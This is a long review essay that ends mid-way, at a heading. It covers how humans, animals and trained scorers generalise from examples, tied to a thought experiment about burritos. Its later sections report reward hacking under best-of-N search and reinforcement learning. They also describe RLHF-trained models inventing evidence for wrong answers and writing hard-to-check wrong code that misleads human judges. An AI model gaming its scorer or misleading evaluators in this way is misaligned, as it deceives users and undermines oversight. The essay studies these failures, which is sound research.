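After one example, people rated most numbers fairly similarly for how likely they were to fit the rule. Those who saw 16 thought 8 a little more likely than 9, and 17 more likely than 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, people rated the other powers of two near 1 and everything else near 0. The examples 16, 23, 19 and 20 fit no simple mathematical rule, so people accepted numbers close to them. Ratings dropped below one half about two or three numbers above the highest example and below the lowest.

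People ignored the other rules that fit 16, 8, 2 and 64, such as "even numbers" and "all powers of two except 32". Tenenbaum loosely describes the rules people preferred as the most specific ones that cover all the examples and are psychologically simple. This description is very close to Arbital's conservative concept, and neither defines what counts as simple.

### Why small rules gain

Tenenbaum explains the narrowing with what he calls the size principle. Suppose the teacher draws each example at random from everything the rule accepts. If the rule accepts k items, each has a probability of 1/k of being drawn, so the probability of a particular series of n examples is

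(1/k)ⁿ

A rule that rejects any of the examples gets a probability of zero. The learner multiplies each rule's probability by its initial weight and rescales the results to add up to 1.

There are 50 even numbers from 1 to 100 but only six powers of two, excluding 1. A single example such as 16 therefore favours "powers of two" by about 8 to 1, and four such examples favour it by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. For 16, 23, 19 and 20, the main candidates are intervals of similar size. "16 to 23" contains eight numbers and "15 to 24" contains ten, so the four examples favour the shorter interval by only about 2.4 to 1. Many intervals keep some weight, and averaging over them produces ratings that fall gradually.

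Tenenbaum compared this model with two simpler ones. One counts how many of the fitting rules accept a number and ignores their sizes, much like an overlap criterion. The other uses only the smallest rule that fits. The full model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings, the counting model for 74%, and the smallest-rule model for 47%. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because there were only eight participants and the model had two adjustable settings. But the smallest-rule model clearly fails after one example, since people who have seen only the number 16 don't conclude that the program accepts no other number.

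The size principle also changes the odd-number example. Suppose the category contains only numbers from 1 to 100 and the teacher drew 3, 5, 13 and 19 from it at random. With the earlier weights as the starting point, the results are:

| Rule | Size k | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 50 | 0.60 | 0.0007 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.281 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 0.14 | 0.430 |
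| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.288 |

The mixture probability falls from 0.99 to 0.71 for 7, from 0.85 to 0.28 for 9, and from 0.60 to less than 0.001 for 21. The maximum-probability criterion still selects 7, 11 or 17, but 21 is now almost ruled out, even though nobody has labelled any odd number negative.

Under the worst-case criterion, every new number now scores zero, because the rule that only lists the examples has 29% of the weight and a cutoff of 5% no longer removes it. If the teacher never repeats an example, the list's weight rises to 63% and the probability of 7 drops to 0.37. As Xu and Tenenbaum point out in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (2007), a learner that started with equal weights on every possible set of items would always favour the bare list and never generalise. The size principle is therefore useful only to a learner that already considers most sets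 implausible.

Adding "and not poisonous" to the rule in the burrito problem changes none of the ten labels, but it makes the rule cover fewer objects. Five harmless examples would favour the longer rule by 100,000 to 1 if nine in ten of the objects that fit "a filling wrapped in a tortilla" were poisonous, but by a factor of only 1.000005 if one in a million were. Nine in ten might be right for everything a powerful system could build, and one in a million for what kitchens produce. The examples came from kitchens, so cooks' habits are enough to explain why all five are harmless. A learner that counted every possible object would become more cautious, which is the hope expressed on Arbital, but it would also adopt many restrictions that users don't care about.

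### Three Dalmatians

Xu and Tenenbaum tested the same idea with made-up words. In their first experiment, 22 adults helped a puppet who spoke another language. The adults saw one or three photographs of objects called, for instance, "feps", and then picked out the other feps from 24 photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. Two further experiments used toys, each with 36 children aged three and four.

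The table gives the percentage of objects that people accepted in the first and third experiments. It uses dogs as the example, but the figures are averages over animals, vegetables and vehicles. The children in the third experiment saw terriers instead of Dalmatians.

| Examples | Adults: other kinds of dog | Adults: other animals | Children: other kinds of dog | Children: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
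| One Dalmatian | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three Dalmatians | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three different dogs | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three different animals | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

The second and third Dalmatians don't rule out "dog" or any other meaning that the first left open. But if the word means "dog", seeing three Dalmatians is a suspicious coincidence, and that was enough to reduce adults' acceptance of other dogs from 76% to 16%. In the third experiment, children who saw only one toy heard it labelled three times, so that both groups heard the word equally often. The children still narrowed the word's meaning only when they saw three separate toys.

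People who give examples can vary them to convey how broad a rule is. Five nearly identical burritos will lead a human listener to a narrow rule, and five varied ones to a broader rule. However, the experiments tested only listeners, and nobody had to choose examples to convey a rule. The results are therefore evidence about intended rules only to the extent that people who give examples expect others to interpret them this way.

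The effect also depends on the order of the trials. Other researchers had found that it reversed when the three examples appeared one at a time. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, investigated this reversal in 12 online experiments with 50 participants each. When the one-example trials came first, people narrowed their answers strongly after three examples, whether or not the pictures appeared together. When the three-example trials came first, the difference between one and three examples disappeared or slightly reversed, because people then interpreted even a single example narrowly.

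Lewis and Frank suggest that people who had already seen three green peppers treated the next one as a fourth example. But the same thing happened when the next pepper had a new name and should have counted as a first example. Lewis and Frank suspect that participants paid little attention to the names. The adults in Xu and Tenenbaum's study all saw single examples first, so order could have affected their results. Order can't explain the children's results, since each child saw either one example per word or three.

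### Who chose the examples

The size principle assumes that the examples are drawn from the numbers the rule accepts. If a learner instead picks the number 13 itself and asks whether it is in the category, the answer is certain to be "yes" under every rule that accepts 13, however many other numbers the rule accepts. Every fitting rule then has a likelihood of 1, so small rules gain no advantage. If the learner chose the questions in Arbital's puzzle, the original weights still apply and 7 keeps its probability of 0.99.

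In another study from 2007, Xu and Tenenbaum found that people are sensitive to this difference. In one condition, the experimenter pointed out three similar objects and called each a fep. In the other, she pointed out one and offered the child a sticker for finding two more feps. To earn the sticker, the children chose objects very like the first, so both groups saw much the same examples. The children who had chosen their own examples extended the word more broadly than the others did. Adults showed the same pattern.

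The adult result came from only 14 people. In *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, Lewis and Frank repeated the experiment five times and found a statistically significant difference in only two. The original effect size for adults was 1.49; psychologists usually call 0.5 a medium effect. Pooling the old and new experiments gave 0.53, about a third of the original. The largest replication, with 500 people and a sample size fixed in advance, gave 0.71. The effect appears to be real but much weaker than first reported. *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization* (Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2010) reports a similar sensitivity in infants.

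The distinction matters for Christiano's proposal, in which the system makes burritos and a judge labels them. Because the system chooses the items, the judge's approval of them is not evidence that the rule is narrow. If the system mistakenly applied the size principle to its own cautious choices, each approval would raise its estimate of the probability that people want only the kind of burrito it already makes.

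### Pigeons that prefer a colour they never saw rewarded

The experiments on words and numbers used only positive examples. Since the 1950s, animal psychologists have studied what happens when the negative examples all lie on one side of the positive ones, as with Yudkowsky's stale burritos.

In a 1959 experiment, Hanson trained pigeons to peck a key for food when it was lit at a wavelength of 550 nanometres. He then gave some groups further training in which the key was sometimes lit at a longer wavelength (555, 560, 570 or 590 nanometres, depending on the group), and pecking at that light earned no food. A control group did not get this further training. When Hanson tested the birds on a range of wavelengths, the control group pecked most at about 550. Birds whose unrewarded wavelength was one of those nearer 550 pecked most at about 540, which had never earned them food.

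This effect is called peak shift. *Odour generalisation and detection dog training* explains that training on a single rewarded stimulus typically produces a symmetrical curve that peaks at that stimulus, and that adding an unrewarded stimulus moves the peak away from the unrewarded one. If 550 nanometres stands for a fresh burrito and 560 for a stale one, the pigeons prefer a burrito fresher than any example. But they overshoot by only about 10 nanometres and peck less at still shorter wavelengths, whereas the system that Yudkowsky imagined might keep moving further from its examples.

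The psychologist Kenneth Spence had proposed an explanation in the 1930s. Reward creates a tendency to respond that is strongest at the rewarded stimulus, non-reward creates a tendency to hold back that is strongest at the unrewarded one, and the animal acts on the difference. Suppose the tendency to respond is a bell curve of height 1, centred on 550 nanometres with a standard deviation of 15, and the tendency to hold back is a curve of the same width but half the height, centred on 560. The difference is then 0.60 at 550, 0.64 at 545 and 0.34 at 530. The peak moves only a short way because the tendency to respond fades with distance from the rewarded example. The theory is incomplete, since subtraction should lower the peak, but Hanson's birds pecked faster at their new peak than the control group did at 550.

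### Extremes and averages in people

People often extend examples further than pigeons do. According to *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, peak shift is hard to find in human studies, where responses or accuracy often keep rising to the ends of the scale. The proposed explanation is that people learn a relation, such as "category 1 is darker than category 2", which is easiest to apply to the most extreme cases. "Fresh burritos are moister than stale ones" is the same kind of rule, so these results match Yudkowsky's worry more closely than the pigeon results do.

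Other people judge a stimulus by how closely it resembles the one they were trained on. *Role of Cue Training, Context, and Stimulus Intensity on Fear Generalization* distinguishes this similarity rule from a linear rule, under which the response rises or falls steadily along the scale. It also treats peak shift as important in research on how fear spreads from one stimulus to others.

A peak shift in a group's average may not reflect what any one person does. Suppose half the participants follow each rule, with these made-up response strengths:

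| Steps beyond the trained stimulus | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity rule | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Linear rule | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The group's average response peaks one step beyond the trained stimulus, although no individual responds most strongly there. Researchers have to look at individual curves to tell this apart from a real peak shift.

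The same arithmetic applies to a single learner that gives each rule half the weight. Its mixture probability is also highest one step beyond the examples, so Christiano's criterion would overshoot slightly, but the similarity rule would keep it from going to the end of the scale. Experiments on pigeons and children can't show whether a trained model contains anything like a similarity rule. The subjects also responded only to lights, numbers and toys that an experimenter had chosen, and none had to search beyond those for the best possible item.

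## Experiments on trained scorers: what they rate highest

A computer can carry out the search missing from those experiments. A trained scorer, such as an image classifier or a model that rates answers, can rate thousands of candidates while a program keeps the one with the highest rating. Most of the experiments below use a single network as the scorer, so they test the single-rule design that Christiano and Yudkowsky both wanted to avoid.

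### Pictures that nobody recognises

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for the pictures that two classifiers, AlexNet and LeNet, rated highest. AlexNet had learned from 1.3 million examples to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and LeNet read handwritten digits with an error rate below 1%. An evolutionary search altered pictures at random, had the classifier rate the results, and kept the highest-rated picture so far in each category.

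With LeNet, the program needed fewer than 50 rounds to find patterns that looked nothing like digits but had ratings of 99.99%. AlexNet was harder to fool. When the program independently altered randomly selected pixels in each round, the median rating across categories was only 22% after 20,000 rounds, though 45 categories had a picture rated 99% or more. When it built pictures from regular patterns with symmetry and repetition, the median reached 88% after 5,000 rounds, about the same as for real photographs. Visitors to a website had used that same method to breed recognisable pictures by picking the ones they liked, and the researchers had hoped their own search would find recognisable pictures too.

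Many of the winning pictures did share something with their category. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. AlexNet had learned features that separate each category from the other 999, and a picture needed only those features to get a high rating. Many pictures repeated a feature, and erasing some of the copies often lowered the rating slightly. Yudkowsky had a similar worry about ever-fresher burritos.

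The result also bears on Christiano's argument that a strange item can't be rated much higher than an ordinary one, because a probability can't exceed 1. A classifier's ratings are nominally probabilities too, yet strange pictures got ratings as high as those of real photographs. The ceiling protects the user only if some other hypothesis lowers the rating of strange items, and a single network is only one hypothesis. Averaging the ratings of three networks with different designs didn't reliably lower them. After 4,000 rounds, the search had found pictures with an average rating of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 categories.

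One remedy is to add the fooling pictures to the training set as their own category. For AlexNet, this reduced the median rating in a new search from 88% to 12%. For LeNet, it didn't help, even after 15 rounds of retraining, when fooling pictures made up a quarter of the training set. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that computer-drawn patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. The retrained AlexNet also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the breeding website into the new category, so it had learned to reject a style of drawing, and a different kind of search might still have fooled it.

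Their main explanation is that a classifier estimates how probable a label is given a picture, but not how probable the picture itself is. The set of pictures it labels "starfish" can be far larger than the set of pictures that look like photographs of starfish. A model that also estimated how probable a picture is could lower its ratings of improbable ones, but in 2014 such models didn't work well on large photographs.

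### Confidence far from the examples

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU networks, a common type, must give ratings close to 1 to some inputs far from the training data. Each unit in a ReLU network passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. As a result, the network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every category's score is a linear function of the network's input.

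Scaling up an input moves it outwards in a straight line, which crosses only a finite number of boundaries and then stays in one region forever. From there on, each category's score changes at a constant rate, so the fastest-growing one pulls further and further ahead. With two categories and a lead of m, the network's confidence is

1 / (1 + e^(−m))

If the lead starts at zero and grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, confidence is 99.3% after 10 units and 99.995% after 20. The proof applies to almost every direction and requires only that no two categories' scores have identical slopes, which is almost certain in a trained network. A learner that abstains when its confidence is low would therefore not abstain on these inputs.

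The radial basis function network, an older design, rates an input by its closeness to the training examples. When an input is far from all of them, the network gives every category nearly the same probability. In the experiments on generalisation, people followed one rule that resembles the ReLU network's extrapolation of a trend and another that resembles the older network's use of similarity.

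The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, but a pixel has a maximum brightness, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also notes. Hein and colleagues therefore tested the idea on pictures by scaling up random noise until a network trained on photographs of ten kinds of object was 99.9% confident, then bringing the pixels back within the permitted range. The network was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of these pictures.

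They then tried two ways of retraining the network. One added noise pictures to the training set and trained the network to give all ten categories equal probability on them. The other first altered each noise picture to make the network as confident as possible, and trained it on the altered version. The table gives the average confidence in the top category, which can't be lower than 10%:

| Pictures | Ordinary training | Noise added | Altered noise added |
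|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the ten kinds of object | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs of other objects | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

Adding plain noise to the training gave almost no protection against a search, and only training that included a search withstood one. Neither method made the network less confident about photographs of unfamiliar objects, which look much more like the training examples than noise does. A poisonous burrito, similarly, looks much more like a good burrito than like noise. As the theorem implies, scaling up an input could still raise the retrained network's confidence to 99.9%, although the typical factor needed rose from 8 to 45.

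The theorem covers networks built from ReLU units and the layers common in image classifiers of the 2010s. Most of the models that rate text today are transformers, whose attention and normalisation steps are not piecewise linear, so the proof doesn't apply to them. Only experiments can show whether transformers also overrate unusual items.

### Choosing the best of many answers

Experiments on trained scorers often use best-of-N selection. A language model writes N answers to a question, a reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer) rates them, and the system returns the answer with the highest rating. Suppose one answer in 200 has a flaw that makes the reward model rate it above any good answer. The chance of getting at least one such answer is 2% among four answers and 92% among 512. A scorer that is reliable on ordinary answers can therefore select mostly bad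 ones when N is large. Researchers call it overoptimisation or reward hacking when true quality falls while the rating keeps rising.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They raised N from 1 to 512 on three sets of questions with known answers: GSM8K (school-level word problems), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks). On GSM8K, accuracy rose with N and then fell. Two other reward models produced the same pattern.

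Their remedy uses a second network to detect unusual answers. As the reward model processes an answer, it produces a set of internal features. The second network learns to predict those features from the question and the answer, using answers that the language model wrote to GSM8K training questions. It never learns which of them were correct. Its predictions should be accurate for answers like those it trained on and poor for others, so the system subtracts a penalty:

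adjusted rating = reward model's rating − λ × (squared prediction error)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers had previously used the same kind of error as a reward, to make systems explore unfamiliar situations, and called this curiosity. Yu and colleagues use the error as a penalty instead, and call this caution. It needs only one extra network, so it takes less compute than training several reward models.

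In the following table, the first figure in each cell is the best accuracy at any N and the second is the accuracy at N = 512:

| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

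The second figures are the better test, since picking the best N requires knowing the right answers. On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at N = 512 by 9.6 percentage points. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% is larger because it is a relative increase and compares the best accuracy with the penalty to the accuracy at N = 512 without it. In the table, accuracy with the penalty falls slightly, from a peak of 82.6% to 81.1% at N = 512, although the paper describes it as rising steadily with N.

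Larger versions of the second network predicted the features more accurately but gave lower accuracy at N = 512, between 78.4% and 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the smaller ones. Yu and colleagues think the larger versions could also predict the features of unusual answers, which would make their errors less informative. Accuracy also depended on the choice of features, and never exceeded 74.9% at N = 512 when the second network had to predict the output of a randomly initialised network.

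### When the most typical answer won

On BIG-Bench Hard, the system did best when it chose the most typical answer, the one with the smallest prediction error, without using the reward model. With only one answer to choose from (N = 1), all three methods have the same accuracy, which can't be much above 17.3%. Picking the most typical of many answers therefore beat taking one at random by about five points, even though the second network was given no information about correctness and was never trained on questions of this kind.

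In one of the paper's examples, a word problem about laundry, the highest-rated of 1,000 answers was long and detailed but wrong, and it left out the final line that the instructions required. The penalty moved it down to 996th place. In another problem, a short, correct answer in the required format rose from 976th place to first. Much of the penalty's success may therefore come from favouring answers with typical formatting.

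That could also explain the fall to 1.7%. Many BIG-Bench Hard questions offer only a few possible answers, so random guessing should score far higher. Most likely, many of the top-rated responses didn't state a usable answer. If so, the result is weak evidence about reasoning, but it is still a clear example of a search finding responses that a scorer overrates.

Combining the rating with the penalty did worse than the penalty alone because the two are added, so a high enough rating can make up for a large penalty. If the ratings are misleading, any weight on them makes the choice worse. But choosing by typicality cannot pick out an unusually good answer, and where the language model usually gets a question wrong, the typical answer is wrong too. The most typical answers to BIG-Bench Hard were still wrong more than three quarters of the time.

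Choosing by typicality is similar to using a conservative concept, because both stay close to examples. But people approved the five burritos, whereas the second network's examples were the language model's own answers, including its mistakes. Someone also has to decide how much weight to give the reward model. On GSM8K, the combination was slightly better than the penalty alone, and accuracy at N = 512 was highest with 80% of the weight on the penalty. On the other two sets, giving the reward model no weight worked best. A user with a new kind of question and no answer key can't tell which case applies.

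A different cautious method, from Huang and colleagues in 2025, keeps the overall distribution of selected answers close to the model's usual output. According to Yu and colleagues, this also prevents the decline, but it rarely beats ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N because it treats all unusual answers alike.

Yu and colleagues also prove that their penalty helps in a simplified setting. Answers are points drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, and true quality is a weighted sum of a few features. The reward model weights those features correctly but also gives weight to irrelevant ones. Let s be the spread in ratings due to irrelevant features divided by the spread due to relevant ones. On average, best-of-N then achieves a fixed fraction of the quality of the best available answer:

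1 / √(1 + s²)

This is 71% for s = 1 and 32% for s = 3. With the penalty, the fraction approaches 100% as N grows, because the quality of the best answer keeps increasing while the shortfall stays below a fixed amount.

However, the fraction without the penalty doesn't depend on N. In the theory, the true quality of best-of-N answers keeps rising as N grows, though more slowly than it could. The theory therefore doesn't reproduce the decline seen in the experiments. It also assumes that the reward model weights every relevant feature correctly, so it doesn't cover a scorer that gives poison no weight. The practical method has a related weakness, because its penalty depends on the reward model's internal features. If none of them reflects the presence of ricin, a burrito with ricin gets the same penalty as one without. The main experiments used only one small language model and one reward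 model.

### When the scorer is a person

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to imitate people's judgements and then train the language model to get high ratings from it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model more correct or only more convincing.

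In one task, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The training reward came from two reward models, one trained on judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. Then 35 people with access to the story had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The model was rewarded if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

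Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, but people approved more of the answers. The last two columns give the share of wrong answers that people accepted, for questions the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Training reward | Increase in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
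| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and contradicted themselves less. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote, though the students spent slightly longer on them than on the earlier model's programs. The training loop used an automatic scorer and no people, yet the habits that raised the scorer's ratings also misled people. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

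Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. The method they used had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on their own model it did little better than chance. This is discouraging for the hope behind *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that people can extract what a model knows, although the model may not have represented which of its programs were wrong.

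Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's 2026 follow-up, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argued that much of the effect came from faults in the training setup. It found that the training code had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained, and that the reward models didn't see the stories at all. The language model couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward models couldn't tell whether it had, so training could only make its arguments sound more convincing.

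Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. When they kept the other changes but truncated the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the study with human judges, and they accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. The original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, because people with little time can't check long documents either.

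The two sets of results are compatible if the outcome depends on what the scorer can check. Without the story, the scorer could reward only plausibility, and the resulting arguments persuaded people who had the story but only three minutes to use it. When both the scorer and the model had the story, giving correct answers was a good way to earn reward. This supports Christiano's view that good behaviour earns reward when the judge is sufficiently well informed, and also Yudkowsky's concern about judges that lack the necessary knowledge. The programming result is less certain, because about 35% of the prompts were cut short there too and the limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain that model with these faults fixed.

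*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a different setup. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48% over the original model. In a marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true but misleading statements. This measure of how often such language appeared is weaker evidence than Wen and colleagues' count of the wrong answers that people accepted.

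## Experiments on ensembles: the average against the lowest score

Developers can train several scorers, called an ensemble, on the same judgements and combine their ratings. The scorers usually start from different random settings or see the examples in a different order, so they learn slightly different rules that fit the judgements about equally well. An ensemble is therefore a rough sample of plausible hypotheses, and researchers can use it to test in practice how averaging the ratings compares with taking the lowest.

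An ensemble only partly resembles the set of hypotheses in the burrito problem. Those hypotheses differ in content and credibility, whereas an ensemble typically has three to five equally weighted members that differ only by chance. If none of the judgements involved poison, five random starts are unlikely to produce a scorer that takes it into account.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose k scorers give an answer the scores r₁, r₂, …, rₖ. The experiments combine them in three main ways:

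mean = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) / k

minimum = the lowest of r₁, r₂, …, rₖ

penalised mean = mean − λ × (variance of the scores)

The mean corresponds to the mixture probability with equal weights, and the minimum to the worst-case criterion. As with items A and B earlier, an answer that one scorer scores low can have the highest mean without having the highest minimum. The penalised mean lowers an answer's score when the scorers' scores differ, and λ sets how strongly.

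The penalty can lower an answer's penalised mean when one scorer gives it an unusually high score, because the disagreement adds variance. If five scorers all give an answer a score of 2, its penalised mean is 2. If one of those scores rises to 7, the mean rises to 3 but the variance rises from 0 to 4, so with λ = 0.5 the penalised mean falls to 1. The minimum stays at 2, since none of the scores has dropped.

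Using the minimum requires care with scales. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers, and only the difference between the two scores affects how well they fit the judgements. A scorer can therefore add 10 to its score for every answer to a question without fitting any worse. This doesn't change which answer has the highest mean, but the scorer no longer affects the minimum, because its scores are never the lowest. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, dealt with this by adding a small term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

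### A gold-standard scorer and noisy labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared all three methods. Collecting human judgements is expensive, so they used a large reward model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that a network learns in training) in place of people. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and the researchers trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on the resulting labels. People who compare answers agree with each other only about 60–75% of the time, so in some experiments the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels.

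They then searched for answers with high combined scores and had the gold scorer rate the results. In best-of-N selection, with N up to 12,500, the minimum and the penalised mean showed no overoptimisation. The plain mean also showed none when the labels were correct, but with noisy labels its gold score eventually fell. All three methods still ended with higher gold scores than the average single scorer, by up to about 30% with correct labels and 75% with noisy ones.

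The researchers also used reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself and can take it much further from its original answers. The table shows how often the final answers beat those obtained with a single scorer, according to the gold scorer. A quarter of the training labels were wrong in both rows:

| Search | Mean | Minimum | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 12,500, scorers with 44 million parameters | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
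| Reinforcement learning, scorers with 7 million parameters | 50.8% | 57.9% | 59.0% |

By this measure, the choice of method made almost no difference to best-of-N, but the mean lost nearly all of the ensemble's advantage under reinforcement learning. With 44-million-parameter scorers and noisy labels, disagreement among the scorers grew about 2.5 times during reinforcement learning on the mean, but only about 20% with the penalty. Training on the mean evidently moved the model towards answers that some scorers overrated.

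Neither cautious method was enough by itself in reinforcement learning. Coste and colleagues also had to penalise the language model for drifting from its original behaviour, with a weight of 0.01. A single scorer needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent the decline, which noticeably reduced the quality of the answers. They also found that a scorer's error on held-out judgements didn't predict whether a search would exploit it. The search exploited scorers with lower errors but not the one with the highest error.

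In the sample answers, combining scorers removed repetition but not factual errors. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the model trained on a single scorer kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The cautious methods removed the repetition, but their four answers put the same airport 10.7, 23.7, 43 and 70 miles away, and at most one of those figures can be right. Combining the scorers helped with the repetition because they differed on it, but it didn't add any information about airports to the scorers or the language model.

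### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks and got less encouraging results. A language model first learns from a large body of general text (pretraining) and then from examples of a particular task (fine-tuning). Reward models in an ensemble usually share their pretraining. To measure the effect of this sharing, the researchers pretrained five copies of Google's T5 model with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and model size.

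The scorers had nearly the same accuracy on held-out judgements, but their scores diverged when a search produced answers unlike those examples. When two scorers with different pretraining each selected the best of 16 answers, their selections differed more than half the time. Scorers with the same pretraining tended to overrate the answers the others selected, so comparing their scores was a poor way to catch errors.

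For summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers selected the best of 64 candidates and used a larger reward model to compare it with an ordinary summary. The larger model rated the selected summary higher 85.3% of the time when one scorer made the selection, 87.3% with the mean of five scorers that shared their pretraining, and 90% with the mean of five that didn't. Because the larger model was trained on the same judgements as the scorers and might have the same errors, the researchers also used a general language model as a judge. Its results also showed that ensembles helped, but they showed more overoptimisation after reinforcement learning.

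The mean usually performed best or close to it, and the researchers found the minimum worse overall. The differences were small, and the minimum did slightly better than the mean on summaries when the scorers were smaller. They also tried the median, which resembles the overlap criterion because the median of five scores is above a given level exactly when at least three of the scores are.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that no ensemble had prevented, and found five:

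- Answers from a helpful assistant turned into lists. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data had this format, but about half did after reinforcement learning.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, although the people's preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.
- The same summaries copied about twice as much text from the original posts.
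- Summaries of news articles trained for factual accuracy became shorter.
- They also left out numbers, which makes a summary harder to get wrong.

The growth in length closely resembles Yudkowsky's worry about ever-fresher burritos. People preferred slightly longer summaries, every scorer learned to reward length, and the search produced summaries far longer than those in the examples. The researchers suggest that the scorers in an ensemble usefully disagree about borderline cases but can all extend the same trend on items far from the training data.

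These results are for an ensemble that used the mean score. Using the lowest score probably wouldn't have prevented the growth in length, because answers also grew longer when models were trained on the individual scorers. It might have reduced the use of lists somewhat, since only three of the five scorers led their models to use lists in half of their answers.

The value of varied pretraining also helps explain a result from Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*. They replaced three separate reward models with one network that had three small output layers, took the minimum of the outputs, and got about the same quality with much less memory and training time. But their separate models all came from the same pretrained network, so the result shows that a single network can provide one limited kind of variety with fewer resources.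 It doesn't show whether such a network can match scorers with different pretraining.

### Counting the scorers that are really independent

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, preprint, August 2026) models these shared mistakes mathematically. It divides a scorer's error on an answer into a part shared by all the scorers and a part specific to that scorer. Averaging reduces the specific parts, because they tend to cancel, but leaves the shared part unchanged. Disagreement among the scorers depends only on the specific parts.

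Suppose J scorers have errors of equal variance, and the average correlation between two scorers' errors is ρ. Averaging their scores then reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging this number of independent scorers would:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Five scorers with a correlation of 0.6 are worth

5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 / 3.4 ≈ 1.47

independent ones. Adding more scorers of the same kind barely helps, since the formula never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 1.67 here. A sixth scorer with unrelated errors would be worth more than a thousand further copies.

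Afrin and Shihab also work out what this means for a search. If extreme errors are no more common than in a bell curve with variance v, the search will on average overrate its chosen answer by at most √(2v × ln K), where K is the number of answers it considers. (This leaves out any error that is the same for every answer to a question, since that doesn't affect the choice.) With errors of variance 1 and 32 answers, the results are:

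| Ensemble | Variance of the mean's error | Limit on average overrating |
|---|---|---|
| One scorer | 1.00 | 2.63 |
| Five scorers, correlation 0.6 | 0.68 | 2.17 |
| Five independent scorers | 0.20 | 1.18 |

The limit also grows with the number of answers searched. Going from 32 to 1,024 doubles ln K and raises every figure in the last column by about 41%.

### What disagreement can't reveal

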